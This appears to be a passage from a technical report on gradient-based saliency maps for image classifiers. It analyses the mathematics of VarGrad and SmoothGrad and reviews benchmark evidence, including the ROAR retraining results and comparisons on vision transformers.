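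The common factor can make one map blank while the other is informative. If $\varphi(s) = s^2/2$, the gradient at pixel $i$ is $w_is$ and VarGrad is $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2w_i^2$, where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. At an image with $s = 0$, the gradient map is zero everywhere, but VarGrad still ranks the pixels by the size of their weights. If $\varphi(s) = s$, the linear model of the previous section, VarGrad is zero everywhere and the gradient at pixel $i$ is $w_i$.

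For the sigmoid, let the class score be the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. Its derivatives with respect to $s$ are $\varphi' = p(1-p)$ and $\varphi'' = p(1-p)(1-2p)$. The Hessian-row formula then gives, for small noise,

$$\mathrm{VG}_i \approx \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\,w_i^2\,\left[p(1-p)(1-2p)\right]^2$$

This leading term is zero at $p = 0.5$, where the gradient is largest. There the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, so its slope hardly varies nearby. The leading term is largest at $p$ of about 0.21 and 0.79.

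The table compares three images whose predictions differ in confidence. The noise in the weighted sum has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert w\rVert = 0.1$, and the values include the first correction to the leading term.

| Probability | Gradient at pixel $i$ | VarGrad at pixel $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.25\,w_i$ | $0.77 \times 10^{-6}\,w_i^2$ |
| 0.79 | $0.17\,w_i$ | $92 \times 10^{-6}\,w_i^2$ |
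| 0.99 | $0.0099\,w_i$ | $0.95 \times 10^{-6}\,w_i^2$ |

The two maps rank the pixels identically within each image, but their magnitudes vary differently between images. The gradient is 25 times larger at a probability of 0.50 than at 0.99, while the VarGrad scores are nearly equal. At 0.79, VarGrad is about 120 times larger than at 0.50, although the gradient is smaller. Differences in raw VarGrad scores between images therefore mostly reflect different positions on the sigmoid curve.

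The leading term also depends on the choice of class score. If the score is the log probability, the second derivative is $-p(1-p)$, so the leading term is largest at $p = 0.5$ instead of zero.

### Many classes

With more than two classes, a softmax probability depends on several weighted sums at once, and the tie between the maps loosens. The calculation is manageable if the logits are linear in the pixels around the image, as they are in a ReLU network until a unit switches. Let $w_k$ be the gradient of the logit of class $k$, and let $\bar{w} = \sum_k p_kw_k$ be the average of these gradients, weighted by the probabilities. The gradient of the probability $p_c$ at pixel $i$ is

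$$g_i = p_c\,(w_{ci} - \bar{w}_i)$$

Differentiating again gives the Hessian of the probability:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{g_ig_j}{p_c} - p_c\,C_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij} = \sum_k p_k\,(w_{ki} - \bar{w}_i)(w_{kj} - \bar{w}_j)$$

The matrix $C$ measures how much the gradients of the logits differ between classes. The Hessian depends only on first derivatives of the logits, and one of its two parts is a product of entries of the gradient map. So although the gradient at pixel $i$ cancels out of the variance, it still affects the variance through the Hessian.

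Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived an equivalent form of the matrix $C$ as the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises. When the label is class $c$, this loss is $-\log p_c$, so $C$ determines VarGrad directly if the class score is the log-probability. If the score is the probability itself, VarGrad also depends on the term with $g_ig_j$.

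Their Theorem 4 gives a condition under which the curvature lies along the gradient. If the predicted class has a probability close to 1 and the many other classes share the rest equally, the loss Hessian has approximately rank one and its main direction is parallel to the gradient. A rank-one matrix of this kind has entries proportional to $g_ig_j$, so the sum of squares of row $i$ is proportional to $g_i^2$. If the theorem held for every confident prediction, VarGrad with small noise would rank pixels in the same order as the absolute gradient, as it does for a single weighted sum.

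The theorem needs a condition that its statement leaves out. The following counterexample is an original calculation. It has two pixels and a predicted class with probability 0.9, and the other classes are equally probable. Brightening pixel 1 by one unit widens the predicted class's lead over every other class by 1. Brightening pixel 2 by one unit widens its lead over half of the other classes by 2 and narrows its lead over the rest by 2.

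The effects of pixel 2 cancel in the gradient of the probability, which is $(0.09, 0)$, but not in the Hessian, which has diagonal entries $-0.072$ and $-0.36$ and zeros elsewhere. For small noise, VarGrad is therefore about $(0.005\sigma^2,\ 0.13\sigma^2)$. It ranks pixel 2 first by a factor of 25, although the gradient there is zero. The number of classes doesn't appear in the calculation, so adding more classes in the same pattern doesn't make the VarGrad map more like the gradient map. Raising the confidence doesn't either.

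Theorem 4 applies if the logit gradients of the other classes differ in many unrelated directions, so that the differences don't add up in any one direction. It does not apply if large groups of classes differ in the same way, as groups of related animals or vehicles might. The maps also agree for small noise if one competing class holds nearly all the remaining probability, because the softmax then behaves like a sigmoid.

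Singla and colleagues tested the effect of the Hessian on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with a ResNet-50 image classifier. For each image, they found the change in the pixels that would most increase an approximation of the loss, subject to a penalty on the size of the change. They did this once with only the gradient in the approximation and once with the Hessian added. The two maps of pixel changes were nearly the same when the classifier was confident and differed significantly when it was not. A second network, which contains sigmoid units and so isn't piecewise linear, showed a similar trend.

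This result is weaker evidence about VarGrad than it might seem. The Hessian version solves for $\left[(L + 20)I - C\right]^{-1}g$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $C$, $g$ is the gradient of the loss, and the 20 comes from the penalty. As confidence rises with the logit gradients fixed, $C$ shrinks towards zero and the solution approaches the plain gradient, whatever the direction of the curvature. In the example with two pixels, the gradient and Hessian versions point in exactly the same direction, but VarGrad ranks the pixels in the opposite order. The gradient at $x$ cancels out of VarGrad's variance, so a small Hessian with an unusual direction can determine the whole ranking.

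### Why the maps might go together in deeper networks

Most image classifiers begin with a linear layer, whose outputs are weighted sums of the pixels. Let $a_i$ be the list of weights that connect pixel $i$ to those outputs, and let $u$ be the gradient of the class score with respect to the same outputs. The chain rule gives the gradient at pixel $i$ as $a_i \cdot u$. Noise changes $u$ and leaves the weights alone, so

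$$\mathrm{VG}_i = a_i^{\mathsf{T}} K a_i$$

where $K$ is the covariance matrix of $u$ over the noisy copies. The formula is exact for any noise level and makes no assumption about the later layers.

The same weights $a_i$ appear in both maps. If pixel $i$'s weights are double those of pixel $j$, its gradient is twice as large and its VarGrad score is four times as large. A pixel with no connection to the first layer has a value of zero in both maps. In a fully connected network, where each pixel has its own weights, differences between pixels in the overall size of those weights would tend to make the maps agree.

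That explanation is weaker for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position. Away from the border, most pixels have similar connections, so the differences between pixels come mainly from $u$. The maps would still agree if the positions where $u$ is large on average were also the positions where it varies most. This is plausible, since a signal that stays near zero in every copy has neither a large mean nor a large variance. But a large signal can be steady, as at pixel A in the first section, so only measurements on trained networks can show how strong the association is.

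### The base method can bring the gradient back

Theorem 2 of Seo and colleagues covers VarGrad over the plain gradient, but not over the other base methods that Hooker and colleagues used.

Gradient × Input is the simplest base method for which the conclusion changes. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Smilkov and colleagues note that this makes sense for a linear score, where $x_iw_i$ is what pixel $i$ contributes to the total. VarGrad runs the base method on the noisy copy, so noise affects both factors:

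$$(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,g_i(x + \varepsilon) \approx x_ig_i + \varepsilon_ig_i + x_i\sum_j H_{ij}\varepsilon_j$$

The product $x_ig_i$ is constant and cancels, but $\varepsilon_ig_i$ varies with the noise and does not. Collecting the terms that contain the same noise value gives the leading term of the variance:

$$\mathrm{VG}_i \approx \sigma^2\left[(g_i + x_iH_{ii})^2 + x_i^2\sum_{j\neq i}H_{ij}^2\right]$$

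The gradient at $x$ is now part of the formula, so the variance is not independent of it even in the narrowest sense. For a linear model, the variance is $\sigma^2w_i^2$, which ranks pixels by the size of their weights, whereas plain VarGrad gives zero for every pixel. The gradient can still drop out of the formula in special cases. If the score is $\ln x_1$, Gradient × Input equals 1 for every positive $x_1$, so its variance is zero.

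The base method and its variance differ at black pixels. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, a map that multiplies by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The variance of that map can, because the formula reduces to $\sigma^2g_i^2$ at $x_i = 0$. Small noise therefore recovers the squared gradient where the original map is blank. This requires multiplying by the noisy pixel value. A program that multiplied by the original value would return $x_i^2$ times the plain VarGrad score, without a gradient term.

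Integrated Gradients behaves similarly, because it multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and a reference image, or baseline. For a linear model with a fixed baseline $x'$, its attribution to feature $i$ of a noisy copy is $(x_i + \varepsilon_i - x'_i)w_i$, which has variance $\sigma^2w_i^2$. If the baseline moved with the noise, the difference would stay constant and the variance would be zero.

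For other models, let $A_i$ be the average gradient at pixel $i$ along the straight path from $x'$ to $x$. Let $B_{ij}$ be the average of $\alpha H_{ij}$ along the path, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The leading term is

$$\mathrm{VG}_i \approx \sigma^2\left[\left(A_i + (x_i - x'_i)B_{ii}\right)^2 + (x_i - x'_i)^2\sum_{j \neq i}B_{ij}^2\right]$$

It has the same structure as the formula for Gradient × Input, except that the gradient comes from the whole path. Applied to the earlier example $10x_1 + x_2^2/2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, the three base methods give these results:

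| Base method | Output without noise | VarGrad, leading term |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (10, 1) | (0, $\sigma^2$) |
| Gradient × Input | (10, 1) | ($100\sigma^2$, $4\sigma^2$) |
| Integrated Gradients | (10, 0.5) | ($100\sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$) |

The plain gradient and Gradient × Input have the same output here, but VarGrad ranks the inputs in opposite orders depending on which one it is applied to. VarGrad depends on how the base method's output changes around the image, which cannot be determined from the output at the image alone.

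Applying VarGrad to Integrated Gradients also rules out the blank map that plain VarGrad gives for linear models. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the class score at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. If their variance were zero at every pixel, their sum would be the same for every noisy copy, and so would the class score.

The drawback is that the variance depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ to show that Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with the baseline $(1, 0)$. The leading terms of VarGrad also change, from $(0.5\sigma^2, 0.5\sigma^2)$ to $(0.25\sigma^2, 1.25\sigma^2)$. With the second baseline, $x_1$ has a positive variance even though its score without noise is zero.

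### Whether SmoothGrad smooths

Seo and colleagues similarly conclude, contrary to Smilkov and colleagues, that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth, but their own formula is evidence against this. They reached this conclusion because they found no term corresponding to smoothing in the series of higher derivatives that their Theorem 1 adds to the gradient.

The series is the smoothing. With enough copies, SmoothGrad is $E[g_i(x + \varepsilon)]$, and averaging can trade places with differentiation, as in the exact expansion of the previous section:

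$$E\left[g_i(x + \varepsilon)\right] = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}E\left[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

The expectation on the right is a blurred class score, the average score of the images around $x$, and SmoothGrad is its gradient. Sarpong and Commey state the same identity for scores whose gradients don't grow too fast. The score must also be continuous, as the logits and probabilities of ReLU networks are. The identity fails for a step function, because the slope is zero on both sides of the step and so averages to zero, while the blurred function rises.

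Expanding the left side around $x$ gives

$$E\left[g_i(x + \varepsilon)\right] = g_i + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta g_i + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\Delta^2g_i + \ldots$$

where $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives with respect to every pixel. These are the terms in Theorem 1, grouped by order. They are also the standard expansion of a Gaussian blur, which lowers peaks, where the second derivatives are negative, and raises troughs, where they are positive.

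For example, if a gradient ripples like $\sin(\omega x)$, its Gaussian average is exactly $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\sin(\omega x)$. At a noise level of $\sigma = 0.2$, a slow ripple with $\omega = 1$ loses 2% of its height and a fast one with $\omega = 10$ loses 86%. For the fast ripple, the first three terms of the series add up to $1 - 2 + 2 = 1$ times the original, so ignoring the remainder would suggest that the noise had no effect.

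VarGrad measures the variation that SmoothGrad removes. Averaged over all positions $x$, the square of either ripple is 0.5. For the fast ripple, the squared SmoothGrad value accounts for 0.009 of this and VarGrad for 0.491. For the slow ripple, the squared SmoothGrad value accounts for 0.480 and VarGrad for 0.020.

Seo and colleagues would be right in a narrower sense. SmoothGrad doesn't change the network, so the network's own gradient stays as rough as before. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, not over neighbouring pixels. The map therefore changes more gradually as the image changes, but adjacent pixels can still have very different scores. For a linear model, the SmoothGrad map equals the weights at every noise level, however irregular they look.

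Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, put the smoothing on a quantitative footing. They use Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, to show that the expected SmoothGrad score of pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(S_c(a),\, a_i\right)}{\sigma^2}$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the image. One can therefore estimate SmoothGrad without computing any gradients, by recording how the class score rises and falls with each pixel's noise. The same expression gives the slopes of the linear function that best fits the class score over the noisy copies, in the sense of least squares. They call that fit C-LIME, after LIME, a popular method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it.

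The experiments testing the equivalence of SmoothGrad and C-LIME used small networks with 2 to 15 input features, trained on simulated data and on records of company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. About 100 noisy copies of an input were enough for the two methods to agree closely. In theory, the number of copies that C-LIME needs grows with the number of input features, and images have far more of these than the networks tested.

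Subtracting the best linear fit from the class score leaves a residual. At a noisy copy, the slope of this residual at pixel $i$ is $g_i(x + \varepsilon)$ minus the SmoothGrad score, and VarGrad is the average square of that slope. The result therefore also implies that VarGrad measures how steep the class score is around the input once the linear part, which SmoothGrad describes, has been removed.

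Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the SmoothGrad map can't change abruptly. They state that if the gradient's size never exceeds $G$, moving the image by a distance $t$ changes the map by at most $Gt/(2\sigma)$. Based on a check done for this report, the constant seems too small. The score $|x|$ has a gradient of $-1$ or $1$, so $G = 1$, but its SmoothGrad value rises at a rate of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ at zero. That is about $0.80/\sigma$, which is more than the stated $0.5/\sigma$. Replacing the factor $1/2$ with $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ gives a correct bound. With either constant, the bound tightens as the noise level $\sigma$ increases.

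Two other properties that they prove for SmoothGrad do not carry over to VarGrad. For a linear model, SmoothGrad is proportional to the weights, and they suggest this property as a sanity check for explanation methods. VarGrad over the plain gradient fails the check because it returns zero for a linear model. SmoothGrad is also linear in the model, so the map for a sum of two scores is the sum of their maps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, list linearity among the widely accepted axioms for such methods. VarGrad violates it because a score and its negative have the same VarGrad map, but their sum is zero and has a blank map.

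### Whether VarGrad estimates a smoothed gradient

The identity for SmoothGrad has led to a mistaken claim about VarGrad. In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey say that both methods can be viewed as estimators of the gradient of a noise-smoothed model, and infer that both inherit that gradient's formal properties.

A linear model is enough to test the claim. Smoothing $w \cdot x$ with Gaussian noise leaves it unchanged, because the noise averages to zero, so the gradient of the smoothed model is $w$. SmoothGrad returns $w$, but VarGrad over the plain gradient returns zero for any noise level and any number of noisy copies.

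A looser version of the claim fails as well. One might hope that VarGrad is the gradient of some other function derived from the model. For the score $x_1^2x_2/2$, the gradient is $(x_1x_2,\ x_1^2/2)$, and the exact variances are

$$\mathrm{VG}_1 = \sigma^2(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \sigma^4, \qquad \mathrm{VG}_2 = \sigma^2x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^4$$

If $\mathrm{VG}_1$ and $\mathrm{VG}_2$ were the partial derivatives of one function, differentiating $\mathrm{VG}_1$ with respect to $x_2$ would give the same result as differentiating $\mathrm{VG}_2$ with respect to $x_1$. The results are $2\sigma^2x_2$ and $2\sigma^2x_1$, which differ unless $x_1 = x_2$, so no function has this VarGrad map as its gradient.

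The claim doesn't fit every form of SmoothGrad either. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values and correctly observe that this form, unlike the signed average, is not the gradient of any smoothed model. They are still right to conclude that VarGrad gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function, because such networks have the same gradients at every noisy copy of the input. The survey also describes VarGrad as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable, which matches the definition.

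## The case that variance maps find the pixels that matter

The best evidence for VarGrad is an experiment that Hooker and colleagues at Google Brain first posted in 2018 and published at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. They deleted the pixels that each saliency method ranked highest, trained new classifiers on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than the other methods.

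### Why the test retrains the classifier

It would be simpler to delete the top-ranked pixels and run the original classifier on what remains, but the result would be hard to interpret. A photograph with most of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may fail because the image is unfamiliar, even if the remaining pixels still identify the object.

Hooker and colleagues measured the size of this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on clean images had an accuracy of 76.68% on clean test images and 0.5% on altered ones. The same architecture trained on altered images reached 63.53% on altered test images. Retraining therefore recovered 63 of the 76 points that the original classifier lost.

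Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore builds retraining into the procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image by their scores.
3. Replace the top-ranked 10% with the mean value of each colour channel. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
4. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on each altered training set.
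5. Measure its accuracy on the test set altered in the same way. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking.

If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels very likely carried information that the original classifier could use. If accuracy holds steady, either the deleted pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. In the second case, accuracy may not fall until those other pixels are deleted too, so the test uses several levels of deletion.

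Hooker and colleagues illustrated the procedure with a small artificial dataset of 16 features. Four carry a signal about the label, and all 16 share a random disturbance about ten times as strong as that signal. They fitted a linear model and then deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, probably because the model had been using those 12 to subtract the disturbance from the other four. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left to delete.

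Retraining has its own problems. For example, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new classifier can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue.

### The scale of the experiment

Hooker and colleagues used three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They counted 18 ways of ranking pixels, including three base methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop), three aggregates of each method's maps over 15 noisy copies of the image, and squared versions of single maps.

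Two controls don't use the classifier. One ranks pixels at random, and the other is a Sobel filter, a fixed formula that gives high scores to edges. A method that depends on the trained weights should beat both.

Each ranking produced ten altered versions of each dataset, five with the top-ranked pixels deleted and five with only those pixels kept, for a total of 540 altered datasets. Training five ResNet-50 classifiers on each took 2,700 runs.

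### What happened to accuracy

The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, after deleting the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest.

| Dataset | Base method | Alone | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gradient | 66.75 | 70.10 | 11.09 | 10.41 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 69.77 | 29.41 | 25.25 |
| ImageNet | Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 64.93 | 15.53 | 14.93 |
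| Birdsnap | Gradient | 56.08 | 65.02 | 12.40 | 9.23 |
| Birdsnap | Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 64.54 | 14.93 | 16.43 |
| Birdsnap | Guided Backprop | 59.76 | 47.71 | 5.21 | 5.20 |
| Food 101 | Gradient | 78.36 | 83.14 | 8.34 | 15.69 |
| Food 101 | Integrated Gradients | 80.87 | 82.90 | 27.81 | 25.15 |
| Food 101 | Guided Backprop | 75.69 | 69.19 | 24.95 | 23.88 |

The controls put these figures in context:

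| Dataset | Unaltered images | Random 90% deleted | Top 90% by Sobel filter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.68 | 63.53 | 65.94 |
| Birdsnap | 66.65 | 38.12 | 44.33 |
| Food 101 | 84.54 | 68.37 | 69.58 |

All three base methods do worse than random deletion on every dataset. So does SmoothGrad, although it improves on Guided Backprop alone. On Food 101, deleting the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad, applied to the plain gradient, lowers accuracy by less than two points. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared beat random deletion by 22 to 60 points, depending on the dataset and base method. Differences between training runs were far too small to explain these gaps.

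The best base method depends on the dataset. The plain gradient, combined with one of the two successful aggregates, gives the lowest accuracies on ImageNet and Food 101, while Guided Backprop gives the lowest on Birdsnap.

Hooker and colleagues write that the base methods are worse than random at every level of deletion, but the accuracies in their appendix include small exceptions. With 10% of pixels deleted, Guided Backprop does slightly better than random on all three datasets.

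VarGrad's lead also depends on how many pixels are deleted. On ImageNet, deleting the top 10% of pixels as ranked by VarGrad applied to the plain gradient leaves 69.24% accuracy, against 72.65% for random deletion. At 50%, the figures are 39.23% and 69.13%. Someone who looks only at the brightest spots of a map is therefore relying on the part of the ranking with the smallest measured advantage on ImageNet.

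### Why the two successful methods score alike

Hooker and colleagues call VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared "highly similar". SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of the SmoothGrad mean. Where that term is small, the two methods delete nearly the same pixels and leave nearly the same accuracy.

The accuracies mostly fit this account. In seven of the nine comparisons at 90% deletion, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are within 3.2 percentage points of each other. The clearest exception is the plain gradient on Food 101, where accuracy with 70% of pixels deleted is 38.88% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 52.05% for VarGrad. If that gap isn't due to chance in the noise used to make the maps, the squared mean was adding useful information there.

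As direct evidence, Hooker and colleagues say that for many images the mean gradient appears to be much smaller than the mean squared gradient. These quantities have different units, so rescaling the class score can change which is larger. The meaningful comparison is between the square of the mean gradient and the mean squared gradient.

A direct check would divide the squared SmoothGrad value by the SmoothGrad-Squared value at each pixel, using the same noisy copies for both, and report the distribution of this fraction over many images. With 15 copies, sampling error alone makes the fraction about one fifteenth when the true mean is zero, so values near 7% at most pixels would confirm that the mean contributes almost nothing. The check should also include the rank correlation between the VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared maps, because their rankings can agree even when the fraction is large,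 if it is similar everywhere.

Hooker and colleagues observed that both methods seemed to delete whole objects, while the other methods deleted pixels spread more thinly over the image. This behaviour does not follow from the formulas, and the researchers left it to future work to explain why it happens and why it helps.

### Squaring, sign and averaging

Squaring alone might explain the improvement, since SmoothGrad-Squared differs from SmoothGrad only by squaring each map before averaging. Hooker and colleagues tested this by squaring a single map from each base method, with no noisy copies. The squared maps did slightly better than random deletion. The largest gain they describe is 8.43 points, for Guided Backprop at 90% deletion. They concluded that squaring helps but can't explain the results of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared.

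Squaring changes the ranking only by removing the sign. A signed map ranks the pixels with the most positive scores first and those with the most negative scores last, so deleting the top 90% leaves the most negative. If positive and negative scores are equally common and similar in size, the remaining pixels are among the 20% with the largest magnitudes. The test therefore keeps half of the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive and deletes those to which it is least sensitive.

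This explanation can be checked against the datasets that keep only the top-ranked pixels. The next table compares ImageNet accuracy when only the highest-scoring or only the lowest-scoring 10% of pixels remain, with the plain gradient as the base method.

| Ranking | Highest 10% kept | Lowest 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 70.47 | 70.10 |
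| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 10.41 |

In the two signed rankings, the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels are almost equally informative, and both groups are more informative than a random sample. We would expect this if the magnitude of a score matters and its sign does not. Birdsnap and Food 101 show the same pattern. Hooker and colleagues themselves suggest that magnitude may indicate importance better than direction does. SmoothGrad's poor result in the deletion test may therefore come largely from ranking pixels by signed score. If so, it is weak evidence that averaging destroys information.

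Averaging probably explains much of what squaring does not. A single squared gradient is a poor estimate of how large the gradient at a pixel typically is. Suppose the gradients at two pixels are normal and independent with mean zero, and one has ten times the variance of the other. Comparing one squared gradient from each pixel puts them in the wrong order about 20% of the time, while comparing averages over 15 noisy copies of the image almost never does.

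The main methods then differ in two respects:

| Method | Ignores the sign | Averages over noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | no |
| Squared gradient | yes | no |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | yes | yes |
| VarGrad | yes | yes |

Only the last two do both, and they are the only ones that succeed. On this reading, the result supports averaging the size of the gradient over many noisy copies, and the variance may have no special advantage. Ranking pixels by the square (or absolute value) of the SmoothGrad mean would settle the matter, but the published accuracies don't include that ranking. If it did as well as VarGrad, the variance would not be essential. If it did badly, finding the informative pixels would depend on the fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away.

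The name of that missing quantity, SmoothGrad-Squared, has since become ambiguous, so results reported under it may concern either of two quite different methods. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which also includes VarGrad with 50 noisy copies, defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the SmoothGrad map and credits it to the ROAR work. At pixel B in the invented example of the first section, this definition gives 0.04, while the mean of the squares is 5.40.

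The experiment with kept pixels also complicates the case for VarGrad. On ImageNet, keeping only the 10% of pixels that VarGrad ranks highest gives an accuracy of 53.38%, about ten points lower than keeping a random 10%. On the other two datasets, VarGrad's top 10% gives higher accuracy than a random 10% but lower accuracy than the plain gradient's top 10%. One possible reason is that VarGrad selects a compact region, whereas scattered pixels give a rough picture of the whole image. Hooker and colleagues considered keeping pixels a much weaker way to tell methods apart than deleting them, because the accuracies fell in a narrow range, but the ImageNet accuracies at 10% kept range from 53% to 71%.

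### Whether the ranking holds on newer networks

All the ROAR results above come from ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 saliency methods, including VarGrad, on ResNet-50 and seven transformer-based networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines. They retrained no classifiers, so their results can't directly confirm or overturn the ROAR figures.

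Three of their measures bear on VarGrad's ranking:

- **Share inside the object.** Add up the scores inside the object's outline and divide by the total for the image. A random map would get 0.18.
- **Pointing game.** Check whether the single highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. A random pixel does so about 60% of the time.
- **Faithfulness estimate.** Blank out the inputs in groups and check whether the change in the classifier's output follows the scores.

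The averages below weight the eight networks equally. Grad-CAM, included for comparison, produces a coarse heat map by weighting feature maps from a network's late layers by their average gradients.

| Method | Share inside the object | Pointing game | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.42 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| VarGrad | 0.50 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
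| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

VarGrad does best on the first measure. It matches or beats SmoothGrad on all eight networks, and Nishankar and colleagues point out that it matches or beats Grad-CAM on five. But this measure favours methods with squared scores. Suppose an object covers 18% of an image and every pixel inside it scores twice as high as every pixel outside. The object then has 31% of the total score. Squaring the scores raises its share to 47% without changing the ranking of the pixels. Since VarGrad's scores are squared gradients and SmoothGrad's are not, a fair comparison would use the square root of VarGrad's scores.

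Squaring a map does not change its score in the pointing game, which uses only the location of the peak. On this measure SmoothGrad beats VarGrad on six of the eight networks, ties on one, and loses narrowly on ResNet-50. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of all maps before scoring them, which avoided the signed ranking that probably lowered SmoothGrad's score in ROAR. SmoothGrad had the best average rank in the pointing game among the 11 methods that run on every network. However, both localisation measures reward a map for marking the object, and a classifier may also rely on the background.

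The faithfulness estimate is closer to what ROAR was designed to measure, and it ranks the methods differently. The plain gradient scores higher than VarGrad on seven of the eight networks, including ResNet-50, the architecture of the ROAR study, where it scores 0.138 and VarGrad scores 0.082. On two of the transformers, VarGrad's score falls below −0.2. The estimate involves no retraining, so it is open to the objection that led to ROAR. The differences between methods also just miss statistical significance once Nishankar and colleagues correct for testing several measures. A second faithfulness measure in the same study, which blanks out random subsets of inputs, gave values near zero for every method and so could not rank them.

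A method's rank on one network is also a poor guide to its rank on another. In the pointing game, the average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger of two EfficientViT networks, which use a form of attention that needs less compute. A good result on ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on a transformer.

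VarGrad's maps were also much less stable than SmoothGrad's on some transformers. Nishankar and colleagues changed each image slightly and recorded the largest change in its map. On ResNet-50, the average was 0.61 for VarGrad and 0.24 for SmoothGrad. The corresponding averages were 16.4 and 0.70 on ViT-B/16, the original vision transformer, and 73.5 and 0.64 on Swin-B, which computes attention within small windows of the image. A few images with extreme gradient variance dominate VarGrad's Swin-B average, which comes from a single random seed.

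Nishankar and colleagues suggest that the cause may be input noise pushing patches across the borders of Swin's windows, which makes their gradients jump. This is hard to accept as stated, because a patch's position determines its window and noise changes only its pixel values. Heavy-tailed gradients are a simpler explanation. Variance squares each gradient's deviation from the mean, so one noisy copy with an extreme gradient can dominate the variance while barely changing the mean.

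## Whether the argument applies to ReLU networks and realistic noise

Theorem 2 of Seo and colleagues, which writes VarGrad as a series of higher derivatives, assumes a smooth class score, but the logits of a ReLU network are not smooth. As long as no unit switches on or off, a logit is linear in the pixels, so its second and higher derivatives are zero. Those derivatives don't exist where a unit switches, but an image almost never lies exactly at such a point. According to the series, then, the VarGrad map of a logit should be blank for nearly every image.

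VarGrad maps of real networks are not blank, including those that Adebayo and colleagues computed from logits, because noise moves the image a finite distance, often into regions where the logit is linear with a different slope. The derivatives at the original image don't determine those slopes.

Despite this difficulty, the gradient at the image still cancels, but the higher derivatives there do not account for what remains.

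The difficulty is also smaller for probabilities than for logits. Seo and colleagues assume a squashed score, and the softmax is itself curved, so their series gives a nonzero map even between boundaries, though it still leaves out the effect of units that switch. Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 use smooth units instead of ReLUs, so the smoothness assumption holds for them, but the noise may still be too large for the first few terms of the series to be accurate.

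A similar problem arises in the theory of training, where gradients are taken with respect to a network's weights. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) argues that smoothness assumptions cannot hold uniformly in this setting. The switching boundaries have zero volume in weight space, but ordinary training paths still cross them.

### The reply that networks approximate smooth functions

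Seo and colleagues answer the objection in a footnote by citing theorems that a network can approximate any smooth function. Those theorems show that there is a network close to any given smooth function, but the proof requires a smooth function close to a given network. Such functions exist, but being close in value is not enough for the proof.

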